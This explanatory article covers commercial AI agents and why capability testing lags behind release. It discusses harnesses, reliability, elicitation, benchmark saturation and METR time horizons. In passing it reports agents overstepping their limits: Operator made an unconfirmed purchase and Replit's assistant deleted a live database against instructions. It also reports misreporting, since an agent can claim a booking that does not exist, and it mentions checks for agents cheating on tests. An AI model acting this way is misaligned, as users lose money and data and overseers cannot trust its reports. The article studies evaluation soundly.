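# What the public knows about the capabilities of commercial AI agents, and why testing lags behind release

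## Commercial AI agents and what counts as knowing what they can do

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps with little human input. A user might ask one to find and book a venue, fix a bug in a program, or work through a queue of refund requests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many smaller companies sell agents to individuals and businesses. Anyone who wants to buy, rely on or regulate an agent needs to know what it can do. That involves several separate questions, and different parties hold the evidence needed to answer them.

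### How an agent carries out a task

An agent is built around a model, a neural network that a developer has trained on very large amounts of data. The model itself only turns text or images into output. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, carries out actions such as opening a web page or paying a deposit. The harness gives the model instructions and tools, and runs it in a loop. Permissions limit what the tools may do without a person's consent.

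Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The same loop would serve a request such as "find and book a room for 40 people on 12 March for under £2,000":

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a description of each tool (web search, a browser, a payment form), the rules on permissions, and the user's request.
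2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as a search for venues.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats. One room turns out to hold only 30 people, so the next tool call opens another venue's page. When the model requests a payment, a permission rule may make the harness stop until the user approves.
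5. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call: the venue is booked.

Much can go wrong here that has little to do with the quality of the model. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to replace older material with a summary. If that summary omits the £2,000 limit, the booking may exceed it. Tools are another source of risk. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that this protection does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere.

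An agent's closing message can also misreport the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, since an agent can report a flight as booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. The guide also states that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the harness together.

### Three kinds of product

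*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and groups them by how people operate them. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, including ChatGPT Agent. The user types a request, and the agent works on it in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. It needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout.

Five are browser agents, which click and type on websites. Perplexity's Comet is one of them, and once a user has started it, it continues without such approval steps. The other thirteen are enterprise workflow agents. With HubSpot's Breeze, a business creates an agent by filling in a template, and an event such as a change in a customer record can then start the agent without anyone typing a request. Approval is the default, but a business can let the agent run in the background without it.

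The company that releases an agent often did not build the model it runs on. Nearly all the agents in the catalogue rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and customers write part of the instructions for enterprise products. So a full account of one agent may need information from three organisations.

### Four questions about one agent

"What can it do?" can mean at least four things.

| Question | For the venue agent | Evidence that answers it |
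|---|---|---|
| Can it ever do this? (capability) | Has it completed a real booking under any achievable setup? | One verified success |
| How often does it succeed? (reliability) | Of 100 such requests, how many end with the right room at the right price? | Repeated runs of the same and similar tasks, in the setup on sale |
| Will it do it unasked? (tendency) | Does it ever pay a deposit when the user wanted only a list of prices? | Many runs in which the act is possible and nobody has requested it |
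| Is it useful at the price? | Does it save more than it costs to run and check? | Costs, checking time and the alternative, measured in real work |

The gap between an agent's capability and its reliability is partly a matter of arithmetic. An agent that succeeds on 75% of tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but its chance of succeeding all three times is about 42%, by Anthropic's calculation. The 98% figure is the relevant one for a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, while the 42% figure is more relevant to a company whose customers each get one try.

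*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently agents perform when they repeat the same task. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on a set of general web and file tasks and a set of simulated customer-service requests, running each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the paper averages this score over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Consistency stayed low for all the models, and overall reliability rose only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose a great deal. The paper used a single harness for each set of tasks, so a better harness might give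 steadier results. Even so, as the paper points out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but too unreliable to work unattended.

Knowing what an agent can do is also different from knowing what it tends to do. Rabanser and colleagues describe two incidents from 2025. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. These agents were already known to be capable of buying and deleting things, and both would have passed a test of those capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that failures like these come from a system's propensities, and that researchers have lacked a formal model of propensities comparable to the one they use to relate a system's ability to a task's difficulty.

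An agent can be capable and fairly reliable but still not useful enough to be worth buying, because someone has to check its work. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of how companies adopt agents, describes one firm that had put a team of agents into production, where people still had to judge whether the output made sense. The running cost is also hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues found that the computation an agent used on the same task varied widely from run to run.

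### Why a test score is normally a lower limit

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can and cannot do. It is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Tests measure only performance, so success is stronger evidence that a system has a capability than failure is that it lacks one.

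*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why success on a test is stronger evidence than failure. If an agent books a room and the venue's records confirm the booking, the agent can book that room. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, but the instructions may also have been poor, a tool missing, or the time too short. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases on a 2024 test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. When another team put the same model in a new harness, it succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in all of them with several. The first result was accurate for its setup but greatly underestimated what the model could do.

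Testers try to close that gap through elicitation, which means searching for the instructions, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's best performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's result, and leaves open how much effort is enough.

An agent can fail a test because the test is faulty. When a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises engineers to suspect a problem with the task before a limit in the model. The instructions for one benchmark task required a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the scoring program checked only one location. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also warns that bugs can make an agent look less capable than it is.

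Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on capability. That seems right if the limit has to be proven, but a long and varied search that finds nothing is surely some evidence. They also allow that, where the worry is human misuse, testers need only be better at drawing out a capability than the people who might misuse it. Buyers who want to know how an agent performs as sold need even less, because they can measure that without finding the agent's upper limit. Tests of a model's tendencies are lopsided in the same way as tests of capability. Putting a model where it could misbehave unnoticed can expose bad behaviour, but good behaviour there does not show that the model would behave well elsewhere.

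A test score is a lower limit only for the kinds of tasks in the test. An agent that answers 60% of a question set correctly should do about as well on further questions of the same kind, but the figure does not carry over to a messier job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts with nominees from more than 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. This is consistent with treating scores as lower limits, because a score can understate what an agent could do in a better setup and also overstate how well it does in everyday use.

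Sometimes, though, a score is too high even as a statement about the test. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may be reproducing remembered solutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says most developers neither track nor disclose this. Faulty scoring can also inflate results. For example, a scoring program that checks only the agent's last message will give full marks to an agent that falsely claims to have booked a venue. Scoring errors can also make scores too low. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, and the agents' accuracy went up on the clean tasks.

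### Who can know what

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) divides the relevant information into upstream and downstream. Upstream information is about how a model was built, and the developer holds it. Downstream information is about what happens when people use the product. The organisations that deploy the product hold much of this information, and often nobody collects it.

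The developer of the model knows the most about what an agent can do, because it has the training data, the model's internals, its own unpublished test results and unreleased versions of the model. But it may not see how the model performs inside another company's harness, with that company's customers.

Outside testers are organisations other than the developer that evaluate a model or agent. They can bring independence and specialist skill, but they depend on the access the developer grants them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they can often only send the model requests and read its replies, and that they rarely if ever see training data or the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that testers still get days when they need weeks, despite some recent improvement. Researchers who test without an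 invitation risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

Unlike a customer, a regulator can demand documents where the law gives it the power. That power is weakest over systems that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a regulator may need facts about such a system to show that the law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown this.

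Unlike these others, a business customer can learn how well the agent does on the customer's own work, by running trials, counting errors and adding up the bills. The customer cannot inspect the model, however, and may struggle to judge the results. *Agentic AI in Industry* found that the knowledge needed to tell good output from bad is scattered across the organisation.

An ordinary user sees a few runs in one setup. How much of each run is visible depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of the agent's actions and reasoning in 10 of the 30 agents they studied, and summarised reasoning in another six. The public has whatever other people and organisations publish, including news reports and academic papers. No one keeps a complete, current summary of this information.

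### What it means for testing to lag behind release

Evaluation lags behind release when a product goes on sale before anyone independent of the seller has worked out what it can do. The lag can also return after a test is complete, because developers update models and harnesses without changing the product's name. A sound test result then describes a version that customers can no longer buy.

Academic publishing adds its own delay. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in language model evaluation papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about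 four points a year.

The size of that gap is uncertain. Among the 746 papers that state when they ran their tests, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may inflate the larger figure, or authors careful enough to give a date may also choose newer models. The survey covers language models in general, not agents specifically, and Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that newer models would have reversed any given result. Their findings on disclosure are harder to explain away. Of the full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers, only 21.2% disclose whether that mode was on.

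## Why one agent performs differently in different setups

Most of those papers do not disclose the reasoning mode, which is one of several settings that can change an agent's score while the model stays the same. The others include the instructions, the tools, what the harness keeps in memory, how much text the agent may process, how many attempts it gets, and whether it works alone or with other agents. Some of these can double a score while others make no measurable difference, and it is often hard to tell in advance which will matter.

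### Instructions and tools

Instructions affect what a model attempts and when it gives up. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used a language model to search the records for causes of failure. One benchmark of web research tasks includes an instruction not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld correct answers they had already found because they were uncertain whether the evidence was sufficient. The benchmark's instructions also require a blank answer when the agent finds nothing, but the harness's instructions required an answer marked "false". Given this conflict, models sometimes submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their accuracy.

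A tool can let an agent do something new, such as paying a deposit, or do something more accurately, as when it runs a calculation in code instead of working it out in text. How much a tool helps depends on the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of models, gives some results with and without tools. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 70.6% to 83.4% on BenchCAD, a design benchmark, when it could run Python. On MMMU Pro, which asks questions about images, tools raised its score only from 83.0% to 84.6%.

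### Memory, and two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The clearest case of a memory effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, uses a plain harness so that all models play under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the same model had finished much longer video games.

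OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, according to the logs, the harness threw away the private reasoning the model writes before each move. At every turn the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. The researchers changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which condenses older material into a summary. The score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also produced about a sixth as many output tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), since it no longer had to start over at each move.

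ARC Prize later tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on games it keeps semi-private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

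The adapter also made the test cheaper at every effort level. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when each must choose what to write down. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it, which is closer to what a customer buys. Comparing a score of one kind with a score of the other can mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, lists Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran in the company's own harness, but a reader who skips the footnote will credit the new model with the whole difference. Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%.

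### Reasoning effort and token budget

Many models offer several levels of reasoning effort, and a higher level is not reliably better. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Those were 2025 models, but Astra's results are uneven too. In the standard harness, maximum effort scored more than three times as high as low effort, but low effort scored worse than no reasoning effort. With the adapter, effort made little difference, though scores were so close to 100% that they had little room to improve.

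A token budget limits how much text an agent can process during a run. When the budget runs out, the run ends and normally counts as a failure, even if the agent was making progress. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents with increasingly large budgets. Agents solved about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. On two public software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. No model finished a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

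A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. This distorts a popular measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. AISI estimated that the strongest models' horizon for an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test that keeps its old budget will understate how fast models are improving.

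AISI describes the choice of how many tokens to allow in a test as a trade-off between underestimating the model and paying for tokens that achieve nothing. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. By contrast, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computation, with no plateau. Each tenfold increase in budget brought roughly the same gain.

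### Repeated attempts and teams of agents

Letting an agent try again is the simplest way to raise its score. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, known as pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, and an 89% chance in ten.

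Putting a benchmark's average score into this formula usually gives too high an answer, because *p* differs from task to task. If an agent always solved 56% of the tasks and never solved the rest, its score would stay at 56% however many attempts it had. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on a single attempt. With *p* = 0.559 and *k* = 4, the formula gives 96%, but the actual figure within four attempts was 68.7%. The agent's failures were evidently concentrated in tasks that it had little chance of solving on any attempt. On the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four.

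Pass@k is most useful to someone who can discard the failed attempts, such as an attacker looking for one working exploit on a private copy of a program. It is less useful for a task like booking a venue, where five attempts could leave the user with five deposits to recover.

A harness can also divide one task among several agents. The "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 Sol coordinates four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI reports that this setting raised the model's score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, from 90.4% to 92.2% on a web-browsing benchmark, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on a security benchmark. Any one of these gains could be luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same setup on a coding benchmark differed by up to 6 points. The rise in all three scores is more persuasive. But four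 agents also use more tokens than one, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work rather than from using more tokens.

### How much does the harness matter?

Researchers who swap the whole harness and keep the model have reached conflicting results. One of the largest effects appeared on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team had tested models in its own harness, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, then ran some of them in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* give the scores:

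| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

After the team corrected grading errors, the score rose from 78% to 95%. The team does not know why the harness made so much difference. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

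*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between those two products and the simple general-purpose harnesses of METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons. METR had reason to expect a difference, because critics often say its harnesses hold models back. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop of acting and reading the result. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, in case Claude Code needed more, but the estimated horizon barely changed.

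This comparison has limits. Companies design Claude Code and Codex for sessions in which a person checks in, but nobody checks in during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR also tested plain GPT-5 instead of the variant that OpenAI had trained for Codex.

Liu and Han ran the most careful comparison, because they measured how much results vary when the setup stays the same. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of about 450 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Some pairings of model and harness still stood out.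 OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another.

The CORE-Bench results come from single runs on 45 tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison with that many tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Opus 4.1's 9-point drop in Claude Code could therefore be chance, but Opus 4.5's 36-point gain is far too large to be.

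Much of the conflict goes away if a harness matters mainly when it deprives the model of something it needs. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a change that shortens old tool results as the model's working space fills up and intervenes when the agent repeats itself or stalls. When the working space held only 20,480 tokens, the change raised the number of programming tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. When there was plenty of space, it made almost no difference, as *Harness or Model?* (2026) notes in its summary of the research. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness deprived models of their own earlier reasoning. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode's poor result coincided with replies that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not let the model continue. If this explanation is right, well-made harnesses should usually give similar scores, with occasional large exceptions.

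The same model can get similar scores in two setups but use far more tokens in one of them. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

The exceptions are frequent enough to upset rankings of models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 benchmarks, nine of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as

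*R* = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*t* + *V*(model × harness)/*h* + *V*(rest)/(*t* × *h*)]

Here *V*(model) is how much models truly differ, the other *V* terms are variation that can change the ranking, *t* is the number of tasks and *h* is the number of harnesses. A value of 1 means a perfectly dependable ranking. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by *t* but not *V*(model × harness)/*h*, and each of the nine benchmarks had used only two or three harnesses. On these benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking combinations of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise the model figures by at most 0.097. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which complete agent did best without showing reliably which model to build on.

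### Counting the setups

Suppose a model has 4 effort settings, runs in 5 harnesses with 3 token budgets, and can use any subset of 10 tools. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of tools, so there are 4 × 5 × 3 × 1,024 = 61,440 setups. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs cost an average of about $1.84 each. At that price, running a 100-task benchmark once in every setup would cost about $11 million. This doesn't include variations in instructions, memory settings or the number of agents.

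Most of these setups don't need their own test. Many differ only in ways that cannot affect the task, such as whether an agent fixing a bug also has a payment form. When settings affect the task independently of each other, a tester can start from one setup and change one thing at a time. That takes 20 setups, including the first, to cover 3 further effort settings, 4 harnesses, 2 budgets and 10 tools. The tester can then predict results for the other setups by adding up the effects of the individual changes.

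In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested whether an agent's performance can be predicted by adding up the separate effects of its components. The study covered all 32 subsets of five components: planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. For a small model answering questions that required looking up several facts, the separate effects accounted for about 92% of the variation in performance between setups. A formula that also included interactions between pairs of components gave worse predictions for setups that had not been used to fit it.

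The remaining 8% could still badly mislead a tester. In 18 of the 20 largest interactions, a component that hurt performance in a smaller set of components helped in a larger one. Adding self-reflection to tools lowered the small model's score but raised the score of a larger model from the same family. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the choice of components made almost no difference. The tasks were short question-answering tasks of at most four steps, and most results outside the main setting come from one run, so the exact numbers may not carry over to long agent tasks. But the ARC-AGI-3 table shows the same kind of problem at a much larger scale. A tester who measured the effect of reasoning effort only in the standard harness would have been wrong about its effect with the adapter.

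Such interactions are hard to predict because they depend on what limits a particular model on a particular task. Testers often learn this only by reading the failed runs, which is most of what elicitation involves in practice. METR's staff looked for tasks on which Codex or Claude Code had fallen far behind, and found that in some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks. On three of their benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. AISI now runs models at several budgets to check whether larger budgets still let them solve harder tasks. Testers fix the problems these checks reveal, run the agent again, and stop when further changes no longer help or the money runs out.

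### Improvements after release

The search continues after a model goes on sale, because the software around it keeps changing. Popular coding harnesses get more than two new versions a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. Most of these changes probably improve scores very little. In the same research, 35 consecutive versions of one harness brought no significant gain with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. But larger gains can appear quickly. The CORE-Bench team published a much higher score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code about a week after the model's original result.

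In some cases the product was better than its published score. OpenAI announced its ARC-AGI-3 finding 20 days after the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol, but ChatGPT and Codex already retained reasoning and used compaction, so customers had the stronger setup from the start. In other cases the product itself changes. At Astra's launch, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, and said it would become the default within weeks.

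New tools can extend what an agent can do further than a better harness does. Once a business connects an agent to its email or payment system, the agent can take actions that no test at release covered, and that business is usually not the company that tested the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges that no evaluation can represent every product configuration or real-world workflow, and gives this as a reason to keep looking for problems after release. Token prices also matter. AISI points out that as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford large budgets, so a task that was too expensive for an agent at release can become practical even if the model, harness and tools stay the same.

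## Why tests take longer to build than new models take to arrive

A better setup reveals more of what a model can do only if the test still has tasks the model might fail. Such tasks take months to write, and harder ones take people longer to time and check. METR's time horizon is a good case to study because METR has published its method, much of its data and many of its own doubts.

METR is small for the attention it gets. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as a 30-person nonprofit in Berkeley whose chart of time horizons investors study for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading. Private philanthropies provide most of its money. The major AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help testing their models.

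### From tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, known as a suite. The version it introduced in early 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each must be self-contained, with a result that a program can mark as a success or a failure. A long task must also be a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because many people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next fault, is closer to what METR wants.

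METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools the agent will get. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeeded in 4 and 9 hours, the length would be √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. When nobody has tried a task, or nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.

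METR first tries each new model on a small practice set to choose a harness and fix trivial failures. It then launches six independent runs of every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs should take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks turn out to need repair, and several people have to review any run in which the agent may have cheated.

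The last step is a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the *h* and β that best match the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

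The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal ln 4, or about 1.386, so *t* = *h*/2^(1.386/β). Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 16/2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours. Other points on the curve are:

| Time a person needs | Predicted chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
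| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would still fail about one in twelve of the tasks that take a person an hour. Its 80% horizon would be 3.2 hours, or about 6 hours with a steeper curve (β = 1). The 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

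The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the agent's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It then put the model's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

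### Running out of hard tasks

To find the point where an agent's success rate drops to one half, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point. If the agent completes nearly every task in the suite, the results show that its horizon is long but put almost no upper limit on it. This problem is called saturation, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated when it was only weeks old.

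Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR's estimates became much less certain as models approached that range:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

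The upper ends of the last two intervals lie well beyond the longest task in the suite, so they come from the shape of the curve rather than from anything the agents did. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this makes models hard to compare over time. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, appeared to have twice the horizon of the previous leader, a model only two months older, but the interval was so wide that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the estimate was too high. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

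Near the top of the suite, small analytical choices also start to matter. In one of several defensible reanalyses, METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, and its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four machine-learning research tasks caused almost all of that drop. Opus 4.6 had done far better on them than its predecessor, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. METR suspects that the model is good at this type of task, which would mean that four of the 228 tasks can change the headline estimate by 40%.

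A model that does strictly better can get a lower score on METR's best-known measure, the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

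The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks it lists as longest, since overestimating a task moves it up the list. One correction for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

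METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. When it moved from its original 170 tasks to the 228 in version 1.1, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a separate set of machine-learning tasks and puts Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, four times METR's. The two suites agree better on the rate of growth. WeirdML's horizons double about every 4.8 months, and METR's had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Time horizons evidently show how fast agents are improving much better than they show what length of task a particular agent can handle.

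Other test suites are also becoming too easy for the newest models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested how well OpenAI's model does when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and the usual curve no longer fit the data well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in spring 2026, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could create similar software tasks fast enough to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. By then, agents had built imperfect but working versions of programs, such as a web browser, that would take people weeks or months to write.

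### METR's November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and open-ended tasks in which success is partly a matter of judgement.

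Agents kept improving exponentially on tasks that a program can mark. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

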